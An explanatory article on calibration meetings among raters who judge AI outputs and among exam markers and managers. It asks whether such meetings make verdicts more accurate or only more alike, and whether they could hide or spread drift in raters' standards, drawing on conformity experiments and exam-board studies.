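# Calibration meetings among raters and the homogenization of judgment

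## What a calibration meeting is and what it is for

A calibration meeting is a session in which people who judge the same kind of material compare their verdicts on the same cases and agree on how to judge similar cases in future. Exam boards hold them for markers, and companies hold them for managers who appraise staff. Teams that build AI systems hold them for raters, the people they pay to label data or judge AI outputs according to guidelines, which are written rules with examples. "Calibration" in this sense is unrelated to the calibration of a model's probabilities, which concerns whether events that a model rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

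### What happens to a rater's verdict

Developers use raters' verdicts both to train AI systems and to check them. For training, a rater typically reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or reads a single answer and accepts or rejects it. Developers then use many such verdicts to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict what verdict a rater would give. They adjust the AI system until the reward model predicts favorable verdicts for its answers. The reward model can process far more answers than people could read, and it applies whatever standard the raters' verdicts reflected.

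A rater's standard is how strict or lenient they are, measured for example by the share of a fixed set of cases they accept. Suppose raters who used to reject unsourced answers begin to accept them when the tone is confident. The reward model learns to predict acceptance, so training then favours confident, unsourced answers. Nothing in the procedure separates verdicts that follow the guidelines from verdicts that result from a change in the raters.

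How much a shift in raters' standards affects the trained system depends on the form of the verdict. When raters accept or reject each answer, general leniency directly increases the number of acceptances in the data. When raters compare answers, the usual reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B from the difference r(A) − r(B) alone. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so a rater who becomes equally generous to all answers has no effect. But if a rater becomes more generous to one kind of answer, the differences change and the system learns to produce more of that kind.

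Training on preferences can change a model's behavior substantially. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, measured how often chatbots offer reassurance when the user needs practical help, a failure they call goal displacement. They tested OLMo-2, an open model family with public versions from successive training stages, on prompts that combined distress with a hard practical constraint. The raw model and the version trained on example answers both failed on 52.3% of the prompts. After further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 13.8%. The experiment did not vary the raters, so it does not show how much a given shift in their standard would change a model.

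Checking works differently, but it depends on raters in much the same way. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model that listens to customer-service calls and scores them could stand in for human raters at Salesforce. One test measured how often the model's score fell within one point of the average of three human raters. If all three raters had scored half a point higher, that figure would have changed even though the model had not. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) used human preferences to choose the judge itself. They wrote three AI judges (easy, moderate and harsh) to score automatically generated data reports, and asked four experienced people which reports they preferred. They used the harsh judge in later experiments because its ranking came closest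 to those preferences. If the four people had shared a different taste, another judge might have been chosen.

All the raters whose verdicts train or check an AI system form its overseer pool.

### One meeting, step by step

Sayyad and colleagues describe their calibration procedure in detail, as do Ariel and Laban. The Salesforce raters were three contractors who had never seen the product. Ariel and Laban, two expert peers, did their main scoring themselves, but they wrote the manual so that hired raters could follow it.

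The cycle starts with raters independently scoring a shared set. Each Salesforce rater scored the same five recorded sessions on eight qualities, from 1 to 5, without seeing the others' scores, which gave 40 scores per person to compare. Ariel and Laban each scored the same ten chatbot responses on three scales from 0 to 3. Independence matters because a verdict formed after hearing a colleague's adds little information of its own. Some teams skip independent scoring. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which concerns messages between patients and health-care providers, the whole research team labelled the first 100 messages together, in batches of 20 over several meetings.

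Then the raters compare their scores. The Salesforce group went through the disagreements one quality at a time. Ariel and Laban discuss a case when the two scores differ by two points or more, which is a wide gap on a scale from 0 to 3. This threshold saves time, but a rater who is always one point more lenient than a colleague never triggers a discussion. To catch this, their manual includes a separate check of the calibration scores for consistent bias, such as a rater who always scores goal displacement too low.

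The discussion ends with a decision on how to interpret the guidelines. The Salesforce raters and a moderator talked through cases where the guidelines were ambiguous and agreed on an interpretation. Ariel and Laban's manual shows the kind of decision this can be. A response whose only advice is to consult a professional scores 1 out of 3 for advancing the user's goal, but "call 911" scores the full 3 in an emergency.

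The two differ sharply in what happens to a ruling afterwards. Sayyad and colleagues left the written scoring rules as they were and kept only informal notes of what the raters had agreed. Ariel and Laban's manual lists eight common errors found in calibration rounds, including mistaking length for substance and marking a response down for bluntness. A newcomer could learn those readings from the manual, while a fourth Salesforce rater would have had only the written rules and someone's notes.

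After the meeting, the raters return to their ordinary scoring. At Salesforce, they scored 209 sessions, each rater in a different random order, without seeing the AI model's scores. Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 responses and were not allowed to discuss scores until both had finished.

One short meeting did not bring the Salesforce raters to a common standard. On speech clarity, one rater averaged 3.74 over the main batch and another averaged 4.85. The gap on audio clarity was slightly larger. All three raters attended the meeting, so there is no way to tell how far apart their scores would have been without it.

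In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two raters answered three questions about each of 120 episodes of AI agents at work, and on one question they agreed only 65.0% of the time. They held a single meeting, planned in advance, then wrote a new version of the guidelines and independently relabelled all 120 episodes on that question. Agreement rose to 74.2%, although Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, slipped from 0.317 to 0.306. The team sensibly kept the original labels, so that anyone can see what the meeting changed, and ruled out repeating the process until agreement reached a target figure.

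### Who settles the reading, and how often

In both main protocols, the raters reach agreement among themselves. Ariel and Laban also have raters resolve disagreements in the main scoring this way. The two raters agree on a joint score, which may be either of their original scores or a third value, and write down why.

Other projects put someone in charge. Burleigh (2026), in *Designing a Rigorous Data Annotation Pipeline*, recommends that two subject experts, called "master coders", label the training cases first and settle their differences. Their agreed labels become the reference answers, which the project treats as correct and uses to score everyone else. The master coders have the last word on the guidelines and lead a call after each practice set of roughly 50 to 100 cases. Raters who reach a preset level of agreement move on to real work, and the rest may practise again. These meetings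 can correct a rater who has drifted from the standard, but they provide no comparable check on the master coders, whose standard everyone else must meet.

Many projects mix the two. In *SafeTutors* (2026), raters of AI tutoring systems label a trial batch alone and then discuss their disagreements as a group. However, they may start the main task only after matching at least 80% of the reference answers on that batch. Crowd workers hold the discussion in a shared document, where a moderator replies.

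Projects also differ in when their raters meet. Much so-called calibration is one-off training. The raters in *ESC-Skills* (2026) worked through five practice items with reference scores and then began. Such a session can correct early misreadings but not habits that form later, which periodic realignment is meant to catch. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students divided citizens' contributions to public consultations into segments. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss difficulties and the cases on which they differed most, and the fifth received a written report. A measure of how differently two people segment the same text fell from 0.10 to 0.08 on average. The team says the meeting greatly improved quality, but the measure captures only how similarly the students segmented texts, and some of the change may have come from practice.

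Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend working in repeated cycles of labeling a batch, evaluating it, and correcting the guidelines or retraining the raters if necessary. One advantage, they say, is that changes then happen at known points. Their survey of 591 publications that introduced text datasets found few mentions of rater training, pilot studies or repeated cycles. Raters may have held meetings that a publication does not mention, but users of the data cannot tell.

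### The case for meeting

The simplest argument for calibration meetings is fairness, since a verdict should not depend on who gives it. For *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), raters labelled emotions in recorded speech. In the part of the data they labelled without calibration workshops, the share of utterances marked as emotional ranged from 5% for one rater to 26% for another. The same recording could be labelled neutral or emotional depending on who rated it, and an AI system trained on such labels learns partly from the chance assignment of recordings to raters.

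Meetings also correct raters' misreadings of the rules. A rater who believes that long answers are thorough will apply that belief consistently, so the mistake shows up only when their scores are compared with someone else's. *DementiaBank-Emotion* also suggests that discussing ambiguous cases builds shared intuitions that written rules cannot supply, but its evidence is thin. Experienced raters wrote that they listened for changes in a speaker's usual pattern, while a new recruit reported working "90% guideline-based", and the difference may owe as much to experience as to workshops.

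If several careful raters disagree on a case, the fault may lie in guidelines that don't cover it. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) uses trial labelling of court decisions only to test the rules. The raters discuss the results together, propose revisions, and repeat the process until disagreement falls to an acceptable level. Sayyad and colleagues found a similar problem after the fact. Their human raters disagreed about what the scoring rules meant for two of the eight qualities, and the team recommended rewriting those rules before relying on any human or automatic scores for those qualities.

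These are good reasons, and the standard handbooks support the practice. Klie and colleagues caution, however, that few studies have measured how such methods affect quality or agreement. The raters in the legal project stop when they no longer disagree much, which shows that they judge alike but leaves open whether their verdicts are right.

### Drift, and verdicts that grow alike

Klie and colleagues call a labelling process stable if its output does not drift, meaning that raters treat similar cases similarly early and late in the project. They list tiredness, distraction, changes in the guidelines and learning through practice among the causes of instability. Their definition covers the output of the whole project, but once raters meet, it helps to track individuals and the group separately. Individual drift is a change over time in one rater's standard, and pool drift is a change in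 the average standard of all raters. Judgment is homogenized when verdicts have become more alike, whether or not they have become more accurate.

An invented example shows how the three can differ. Four raters judge the same 100 answers in January and again in June. In between, rater D becomes more lenient and would accept 90 in June if nobody intervened. The table shows how many answers each rater accepts.

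| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 55 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| June, no meeting | 50 | 55 | 65 | 90 | 65 |
| June, after a meeting that settles on the average | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| June, after a meeting that settles on D's reading | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Without a meeting, D's drift is easy to spot because D accepts 20 more answers than in January, while the other three have not changed. The pool has drifted by 5. If the raters meet and settle on the average, the pool has still drifted by 5, but the June figures no longer show that D caused it, and D now looks slightly stricter than in January. If they adopt D's reading, the pool drifts by 30. After either meeting the four raters agree perfectly, assuming that they accept the same answers. An agreement score, which measures how often raters give the same verdict beyond what chance would produce,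 would therefore be highest in the two rows where D's drift is hardest to find.

Rater D's standard could have changed for many reasons. One possibility is an AI-induced shift, a change in standard that comes from seeing or using an AI system's output. This is especially worrying because many raters may work with the same few systems.

Do calibration meetings, and the guideline updates that come out of them, hide the drift of individual raters by pulling everyone to a consensus? And if a few raters have picked up a shift in judgment from AI, can the meetings spread it to the whole overseer pool? Much of the evidence on both questions comes from exam marking, workplace appraisal and social psychology, where researchers have tested such meetings most directly.

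## Who moves whom when raters discuss a case

A meeting can hide or spread a change in one rater's standard only if the meeting changes how somebody judges. Suppose one rater accepts a chatbot's answer, a colleague rejects it, and after ten minutes of discussion both accept it. The colleague may have heard a point she had missed, or she may have wanted to stop being the odd one out. The agreed verdict is the same either way, but her reason for changing her mind may affect how she judges later cases.

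### Two reasons for giving way

Psychologists call it informational influence when a person takes other people's judgments as evidence. If three careful colleagues all reject an answer, it probably has a flaw. Normative influence comes from wanting to meet other people's expectations and avoid the discomfort or consequences of disagreeing. Deutsch and Gerard drew this distinction in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) because they thought most investigators had lumped different social pressures together as "group" influence.

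The two kinds of influence differ in how long they last. *Influencing and Conforming*, a textbook chapter, explains that informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, meaning that the person's opinion changes. Someone who conforms only to stay on good terms need not change their opinion. A rater persuaded by an argument will probably apply the new reading to the next several hundred cases, when nobody is watching, but one who merely gave in may return to her old standard by the afternoon. In that case, the meeting has changed little beyond the labels on the discussed cases.

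In practice the motives mix. Herbert, Joyce and Hassall, in *Assessment in higher education*, interviewed people who mark professional accounting exams. One lead marker said that when peer pressure singles you out as the person "out of sync", this is "a powerful message and it changes attitudes and thinking". In this account, the discomfort comes before the change of mind.

### A light in the dark and lines on a card

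In 1935 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed how people influence each other's judgments when there is no clear answer. He sat people in a dark room, showed them a small, still point of light, and repeatedly asked how far it had moved. Such a light seems to wander because the eye has nothing to compare its position with. People judging alone each settled into a typical estimate, and these estimates varied widely. When two or three people called out their estimates together, the figures drew closer until the group had a norm. People who had started in a group kept to its norm when Sherif later tested them alone. People who had first judged alone also moved toward each other in a group, but not as closely. If the same holds for raters, newcomers will be easier to align than experienced raters.

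Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth in length, a task that people working alone almost never got wrong. Each real participant sat among several others who were secretly working for Asch and who, on certain rounds, all named the same wrong line. Asch stresses that participants had to announce their judgment publicly, just after a group of equals had stated a wrong one. On those rounds, participants went along with the error about a third of the time, though roughly a quarter never did. Some said afterwards that they had come to doubt their own eyes, and others that they had known the answer was wrong but had not wanted to stand out.

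Asch also studied what weakened the pressure to conform, and reported the results in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955). A single opponent had hardly any effect on people's answers. When people faced a larger majority, having one ally who gave the correct answer cut how often they yielded to about a quarter of its former level.

Deutsch and Gerard adapted Asch's task to separate the two kinds of influence. Participants who answered anonymously from separate booths still yielded, though less often, so fear of standing out cannot be the whole explanation, even when the correct answer is plain. Those who had written down their own answers before learning the others' yielded far less. Yielding rose sharply when the experimenters promised a prize to the groups with the fewest errors. The prize condition is the closest to a workplace, because raters on one project are colleagues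 with shared targets. Deutsch and Gerard argued that the people in Sherif's and Asch's experiments, by contrast, had not really been acting as members of a group.

### Which experiment a labeling dispute resembles

Most disputes that reach a calibration meeting are ambiguous, like the light in Sherif's experiment, rather than clear-cut, like the lines in Asch's. Raters rarely need to discuss whether an answer contains a link, but they do discuss whether a blunt answer is unkind, or whether two sentences of advice are enough for someone in distress, and they have no objective way to settle these questions. Macmillan's *Conformity*, another textbook section, notes that people look to the group for accurate information when they are uncertain or doubt their own judgment. A rater facing an unclear case has good reason to do so, since her colleagues' readings are among the best evidence she has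 of what the guidelines mean.

Ambiguity therefore makes a rater's standard easier to change and the change harder to notice. A rater who yields on a plain fact usually knows it and could tell a supervisor later, but one whose sense of "unkind" has shifted in discussion may think she now understands the guidelines better, which may be true.

Unlike Sherif's participants, who exchanged only numbers, raters can give reasons and point to a sentence in the guidelines, so a group may converge because one of them has the better argument. Some disputes also have a clear answer. If an AI agent claims to have sent an email that doesn't appear in its log, and one rater has read the log while three tired colleagues have not, that rater is in the position of Asch's participant. Having an ally and having written down a verdict before the discussion matter most in that case.

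### The account from Google's raters

The Guardian reported in September 2025 that people who rate the output of Google's AI took part in "consensus meetings", where two raters whose verdicts differed discussed their disagreement. An anonymous rater said that in practice the more domineering of the two made the other change their answers. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies the human work behind AI, told the newspaper that social dynamics affect such decisions, and that people with more cultural capital or more motivation may sway the result.

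This is one anonymous testimony, so it does not show how often such meetings went that way. A colleague who took the other side might have said that a good argument won. Casilli's comment is a general observation about groups and does not confirm what happened in these meetings.

The claim is still plausible, because two people cannot form a majority, so they have to compromise or one has to give way. Asch found that a lone opponent hardly moved people on plain facts, but raters seldom disagree about plain facts, and a confident colleague can prevail more easily when neither person can check. Ariel and Laban's option of a joint third score is one guard against this. Norway's rules for oral school exams instead let the external examiner decide when the two examiners disagree.

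### Inside the exam boards' meetings

Teams that publish rated data often report how agreement changed after a discussion, but seldom who persuaded whom. Exam boards have let researchers study these discussions more closely. For *Marking time*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, Elliott recorded and transcribed five day-long meetings of markers for history and English A levels, the exams that most British students take at 18. Markers at these meetings score sample essays, and a principal examiner, who is responsible for the questions, sets the standard that everyone else must match. In a briefing at the start of each meeting, markers were told to reach a common understanding of the mark scheme "as the Principal Examiner directs".

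Senior examiners prevailed in most disagreements because they had usually fixed the marks before the meeting. At one large history meeting, the chief examiner told the others not to question marks and to "accept what God is doing". She said it with some humor, but Elliott judged the intent serious, and the mood turned noticeably hostile. In an online history meeting, a team leader admitted that the senior examiners had wavered over one essay, but he still had to dismiss his team's arguments because he had no power to change the mark.

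Only one meeting worked differently. Five people sat round one table for an English paper, and the principal examiner asked everyone to read an essay and decide on a mark before they talked. He listened more than he spoke, and on one essay he gave up his own earlier mark, admitting that he had been "thrown by the apparent brevity", though he still had the final say. Elliott suggests that he may have been hesitant partly because two people senior to him were in the room. He was also freer to change his mind because no other team was using his marks. In the larger exams many teams worked from the same set of marked essays, and if a leader had given way to one team, that team would have marked to a different standard from the rest. A company that splits a few hundred raters into separate sessions faces the same constraint.

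Who spoke first also mattered. Markers were supposed to judge independently, but one team leader dropped hints about nearly every essay. She would call one "a nice script" before the team had read it. Once, she praised a student's use of sources just before her team announced their marks, then had to wait while they all picked up pens and changed what they had written. She laughed and told them, "you've got the clue we liked it". Elliott interprets this as kindness toward nervous markers, and it probably was. But the leader could learn little from the marks the team then announced. Asch argued, in a passage that Macmillan reprints, that consensus is productive only when each person contributes independently from their own experience and insight.

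Some of the online meetings used visible votes. In the history meeting, 54% of markers put the first essay in the principal examiner's level, and by the sixth essay all of them did, though the figure fell from 93% on the third essay to 73% on the fifth. Some of the overall rise was surely learning. But before each vote the markers had also heard a principal examiner read the essay aloud with comments and sum it up, and after each vote they heard how many had chosen correctly. The later essays may also have been easier to place. In the online English meeting, the principal examiner named the possible bands one by one and waited about eight seconds for ticks after the right band and about four after a wrong one. She may only have been waiting for the ticks to stop appearing. Elliott notes that markers could watch the number of ticks grow, so they may also have felt pressure to conform.

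Markers also had a practical reason to match their leader. After each exam session the boards grade every marker and invite back only those with an A or a B.

### When the outlier gets a hearing

The accounting body that Herbert and colleagues studied handled disagreement more openly. Markers scored two sample papers before the meeting, and the chair wrote everyone's scores for the first one on a flip chart. The scores could easily span ten percentage points on a paper worth about 50. The markers who gave the highest and lowest scores then had to justify them, and the group might talk for an hour before agreeing on a mark.

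Making outliers explain themselves in front of colleagues can embarrass them into agreeing, but it also guarantees them a turn to speak. Herbert and colleagues, who have held various positions in such meetings, write that an outlying marker often makes the case successfully and the standard moves, though they give no count. If they are right, a single rater can shift a whole group without holding any rank, as long as the procedure makes the group listen. This is useful when the outlier has noticed something the others missed, but a rater who has grown used to an AI system's style would get the same hearing.

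People in these meetings disagreed about who decided. One marker described the process as fairly democratic, another as "a consultative dictatorship" in which the strength of the arguments usually settled the matter but the examiner had the final say. The institute's director of examinations said that a lead marker must not run the meeting as a democracy and change things under pressure. These accounts come from interviews with nine members of one marking team and the director. They reflect how people remember and justify their meetings, and nobody checked them against a recording.

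Expertise gave some people influence that their position did not. One lead marker said that a colleague was much better than him at mathematics and that he was not embarrassed to ask for an explanation. Deferring in this way is a reasonable form of informational influence, because the colleague did know more. It becomes a problem when raters mistake confidence for knowledge. When they discuss the tone of a chatbot's answer, they have no worked solution to check a confident opinion against.

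Raters who adjust their standard after a discussion sometimes overcorrect. Herbert and colleagues have often seen markers who scored one sample paper too high or too low overcompensate on the next. Some of Elliott's examiners likewise said they had been too generous earlier in the day and then leaned toward severity. A rater's standard just after a meeting may therefore be a reaction to the meeting and a poor guide to the standard the rater will settle on.

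### Average, majority or leader

Which view prevails depends partly on the form of the verdict. Raters of equal standing who disagree about an unclear case can meet in the middle if they are scoring on a scale, as Sherif's groups did. If they must accept or reject, someone has to give way on each case, although raters can trade concessions across several cases or write a rule that accepts some disputed answers and not others.

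If nobody has the final say, the number of people on each side matters more. A majority has the most influence when the dissenter has no ally. A dissenter may also take several colleagues' agreement as evidence, but it is weak evidence if they all followed whoever spoke first.

Raters adopt the leader's view when one person controls the reference answers, or when separate groups must all reach the same ruling. *Learning to think alike* (Johnson and Mercer, 2019) describes an exam organization in which a team leader remotely oversees the training of a group of markers and is responsible for the quality of their marking. That role makes it natural for the group to settle on the leader's reading. Someone without a formal role can have the same effect by speaking first and sounding sure while the others hesitate. Leaders sometimes change their own view, as the English examiner did, when they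 hear the others' marks before defending their own and have the power to change the ruling.

Who moves whom can make a large difference. In the invented example from the previous section, the four raters each accepted 65 answers after settling on the average and 90 after adopting rater D's reading. If A, B and C instead treat D as the odd one out and agree among themselves, the number accepted is about 57, slightly stricter than the January average, and D's shift has no effect on the pool. If everyone's independent scores were on a flip chart, the other three would see before anyone spoke that D accepts 25 more answers than the next most lenient rater. If D opens by summing up each case, the others may never find out how differently they would have judged it.

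## Do meetings make judgments more accurate or only more alike?

High agreement after a meeting may mean that the raters found the right reading of the guidelines, or that they all adopted one person's mistake. To find out which happened, researchers need to compare verdicts from before and after the meeting with an answer that the raters did not settle among themselves. They also need similar raters who did not meet, because people improve with practice and written instructions. Exam boards have run several experiments that come close to this design. Evidence from companies is harder to interpret, because nobody knows an employee's true performance.

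### Individual errors and the error of the average

Suppose three raters score an answer that deserves a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. They give it 2, 4 and 6, so they miss by 3, 1 and 1 points, about 1.7 on average. In a meeting they settle on their average, 4, and each misses by 1. The average error has fallen by 40%, but the raters have learned nothing about the answer, and their average score is still off by 1 point.

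The same arithmetic holds for any set of scores. If t is the correct score, m the raters' average and x one rater's score, then

(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their scores. In the example, this is 1 = 3.67 − 2.67 before the meeting and 1 = 1 − 0 after it. When raters converge on their own average, individual error and variance shrink by the same amount. The average improves only if the meeting moves it closer to the correct score.

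The value of reducing individual raters' error depends on how the developer uses their scores. If a single rater judges each answer, the reduction helps because the result depends less on which rater got the case. If the developer averages three raters' scores, converging on that average doesn't improve the result, and the developer loses the spread, such as 2 to 6, that would have marked the answer as a hard case.

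### Psychology examiners with and without a meeting

*Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* (Raikes, Fidler and Gill, 2009) isolated the effect of a meeting more cleanly than most studies. The researchers recruited 24 examiners for two British psychology exams that none of them had marked before. Twelve had marked other psychology exams and twelve were new to examining. Half of each group, chosen at random, attended a meeting.

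All the examiners began by marking a large set of real answers to short questions worth 2 or 4 marks and essay questions worth 12. They then went through standardization, the exam boards' term for bringing markers to a common standard. They read an introduction to marking and a guide to applying the mark scheme, marked five answers to each question, opened an envelope with a team leader's marks and reasons, and marked five more. Examiners who were not meeting then opened a second envelope with written explanations of the correct marks. The others went to Cambridge, where the team leaders discussed the same answers with them, explained the correct marks and took questions. They received the same written explanations at the end of the meeting. Finally, each examiner marked ten more answers per question and discussed them with a team leader by phone.

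The experiment therefore tests what a meeting adds for people who already have good written explanations and a personal call. The table shows how far, on average, examiners' marks were from the team leader's. The standardization covered the "trained" questions but not the "untrained" ones, which were similar. The researchers adjusted the later figures for differences in starting accuracy.

| Question | Before, all examiners | After, with a meeting | After, without a meeting |
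|---|---|---|---|
| 2 marks, trained | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 2 marks, untrained | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 4 marks, trained | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 marks, untrained | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Essay, trained | 2.14 | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| Essay, untrained | 2.04 | 1.51 | 1.35 |

After standardization, examiners' essay marks were roughly a quarter to a third closer to the team leader's, whether or not the examiners had met. The improvement carried over to essay questions that the training had not covered, so they had probably learned something more general than the right marks for a few examples. Every group was standardized, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

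The meeting itself made little difference. On the trained 2-mark questions, it reduced error by about one mark in every 25 answers. On the untrained essays, examiners who had stayed at home were more accurate, by about a sixth of a mark out of 12. Both differences were statistically significant in the researchers' tests, but those tests treated each mark as a separate observation (4,600 for the 2-mark questions) when only about two dozen people had given them. A few unusually careful examiners in one group could produce gaps of this size. Raikes and colleagues called the benefit of meeting "variable, small and questionable", which seems right.

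On the trained essays, new examiners who attended the meeting marked less accurately than those who did not (off by 1.81 marks, against 1.51), while experienced examiners who attended marked more accurately (1.46, against 1.59). Earlier research that Raikes and colleagues cite had found that graduates with no marking experience improved much more than experienced examiners after a meeting, at least on questions that were complicated to mark. But everyone in that research attended a meeting, so the graduates might have improved as much from materials sent by post.

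### The question on which everyone got worse

On the trained 4-mark question, every group ended up further from the team leader's marks than the examiners had been at the start. The average distance before standardization was 0.52. Afterwards it was 0.59 for experienced examiners who had met, 0.73 for both groups that had not met, and 0.86 for new examiners who had met.

The groups that did not meet also got worse, so the main cause must be something all four groups shared, such as the written explanations, the phone calls or the second set of answers. Those answers may have been harder to mark, even though the researchers had matched them to the first set. The meeting seems to have made the decline smaller for experienced examiners and larger for new ones.

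The team leader's role makes the result harder to explain. The same person wrote the explanations, led the discussion of the short questions, phoned the examiners and set the reference marks. If the examiners had adopted this person's standard, they would have moved closer to the reference marks even if that standard was poor. They moved away, so they must have learned something other than the standard the leader applied. The explanations may have described that standard badly, or the examiners may have generalized too far from a few examples. The leader may also have marked inconsistently. A second expert's marks would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but Raikes and colleagues had only one set.

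For the same reason, we know that the examiners came to differ more from one respected judge, but not whether they became worse judges of the answers. The results also don't show whether the examiners grew more alike. If all of them had become more generous in the same way, they would have agreed better with each other while moving away from that judge. The published figures give the size of each difference but not its direction, so we can't use them to distinguish such a shared shift from general confusion.

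The caveat also applies to the questions where examiners improved. A company that scores its raters against one lead's reference answers may read a falling error rate as growing accuracy, but the rate measures how closely raters match the lead. If the lead is good, raters who move closer to the lead also become more accurate. Raikes and colleagues chose leaders who had supervised teams successfully in the real exams, on the recommendation of senior colleagues, which is somewhat reassuring.

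Real marking also differs from the experiment in ways that could favor either method. The leaders had little practice running such meetings, and the participants knew that no student's grade depended on their marks. Exam boards keep sampling examiners' work after standardization and can retrain or remove people whose marking is poor.

### Other experiments with exam markers

*Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) describes an experiment in which markers of a history exam for 16-year-olds marked a small sample of papers and then split into three groups. In one group's meeting, the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme. In another's, the markers reached decisions together. The third group did not meet. When all of them marked a second sample, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how consistently the groups marked. The choice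 between a ruling and a consensus may still matter a great deal for which standard the markers adopt.

The team suggested that these markers may already have shared a standard, because they had all marked another paper in the same exam that summer, probably knew the same conventions from teaching, and worked from a clear mark scheme. Two of the same researchers later tested experienced biology examiners and also found that a meeting on its own had little effect. Most combinations of meetings and feedback reduced error, but the groups had started from such different levels that the methods were hard to compare.

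Markers still valued the meetings. In Greatorex and colleagues' survey of 35 participants in the history experiment, the coordination meeting scored 6.25 out of 7 for usefulness, the same as the mark scheme. One participant wrote of marking "more consistently and with more confidence after the meeting". Markers who had not met rated discussion with other examiners 5.7, while those who had attended the principal examiner's meeting rated it 4.0. Markers' feeling that they have become more consistent is poor evidence that they have, but the researchers also warned against concluding from their results that exam boards should abolish meetings.

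In a companion experiment, some English examiners received sample essays from the middle of each grade level, some received essays that only just reached it, and some received none. The average size of their errors did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who had studied samples from the middle of each level marked more strictly than the rest. Both can be true because a marker who goes from one mark too generous to one mark too strict is just as far from the reference as before. The choice of samples had changed a group's standard, which the size of the errors alone would not have shown.

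AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review commissioned by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, found little consistent evidence that meeting face to face made marking more reliable than online training did. In one American study of student essays, training in person took about three times as long as training online and produced marks of similar quality. In another study, both kinds of training slightly improved the marking of history papers, and the researchers suspected that the markers had been too good at the start to improve much. These studies mostly compare one kind of training with another, so they provide less evidence on how training compares with no training. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues' *Grant Peer Review* (2015) found that a short training video, without a meeting, raised both agreement and accuracy among professors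 who then scored descriptions of research proposals.

AlphaPlus also points out that almost all the experiments are one-offs. A marker who skips one meeting may do fine for a month but drift away from colleagues over a year. Only one study in the review followed markers across several exam sessions, and it had no comparison group. This research has therefore hardly tested the best argument for regular meetings, which is that they stop raters from drifting apart.

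### Calibration among managers

Workplace appraisal provides better evidence that meetings can improve accuracy. Two field studies compared the ratings that managers gave employees before and after calibration meetings. Ratings after the meetings correlated more strongly with other measures of job performance, were less lenient, and depended less on which manager gave them. Managers felt the meetings gave them more information and a clearer common frame of reference.

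Better correlation with outside measures is what we would expect if discussion added knowledge and did more than smooth out differences. But managers discussed some of those same measures in the meetings, so they may have adjusted ratings to match figures they had just heard. The researchers acknowledge this, but answer that an employer would usually want ratings to reflect such figures, and that the ratings changed in other ways too. Their answer makes sense for appraisal, where a sales figure is relevant evidence about an employee. Raters of AI outputs seldom have equivalent evidence, except where they can check a fact or a log.

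Demeré, Sedatole and Woods, in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (2019), studied a large multinational company where supervisors rated their staff and committees of more senior managers then reviewed the ratings and could change them. The committees changed about a quarter of the ratings. In a later article for SF Magazine, the researchers reported that about 80% of the changes lowered a rating. Committees tended to lower the ratings given by supervisors who were more generous than average and raise those given by harsher supervisors.

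In one study, calibration committees made supervisors' ratings more consistent and less lenient, but the ratings also bunched more closely around the middle of the scale, which made outstanding employees harder to pick out. Making ratings more consistent can therefore remove information about performance. A supervisor whose ratings are higher than everyone else's may be lenient or may have an unusually good team, and the study had no independent measure of performance to distinguish the two. The committees were, however, less likely to overrule a supervisor when the employee was many levels below them and the supervisor therefore knew more.

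Supervisors also learned from the changes. If the committee had lowered a supervisor's rating of an employee, the supervisor usually gave that employee a lower rating the next time. Calibrating raters is efficient because one correction affects many later judgments, but wrong corrections affect them just as much.

Companies can reward people for using the whole scale. *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2020) followed 952 supervisors at an international professional services firm from 2010 to 2012. The firm's committees gave lower ratings to supervisors who seemed to inflate their subordinates' scores, and supervisors who distinguished more sharply between subordinates were more likely to be promoted. An AI company that scores raters only on how closely they match the group gives them the opposite incentive. Expecting a committee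 review can also affect people's initial ratings. *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found some evidence in an online experiment that people rated more generously when they expected a committee of their peers to review the ratings.

### What discussion does to a crowd's answers

Psychologists can test accuracy more directly, because they can ask questions with known answers. The average of many independent guesses is often better than most of the individual ones, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) report an experiment with 144 people. Even mild influence from learning what others had guessed made the guesses less varied without making the crowd's answer more accurate.

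They also described two less obvious effects. As the range of guesses narrowed, the truth ended up closer to the edge of the range. If independent guesses run from 40 to 90 and the truth is 50, an outsider can see that 50 is plausible, but if the guesses narrow to between 48 and 70, the outsider will probably expect an answer near 60. People also became more confident as their guesses converged, but not more accurate. The history marker who felt more confident after a meeting may have had good reason, but could have felt the same without becoming more accurate.

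Other researchers have found that seeing other people's answers helps individuals. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people played a guessing game in groups of six. Their median error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw the others' guesses once, and to 9.8 after a second round. This is consistent with Lorenz and colleagues' findings, because individuals can get closer to the truth by moving toward the group's average while the average does not change.

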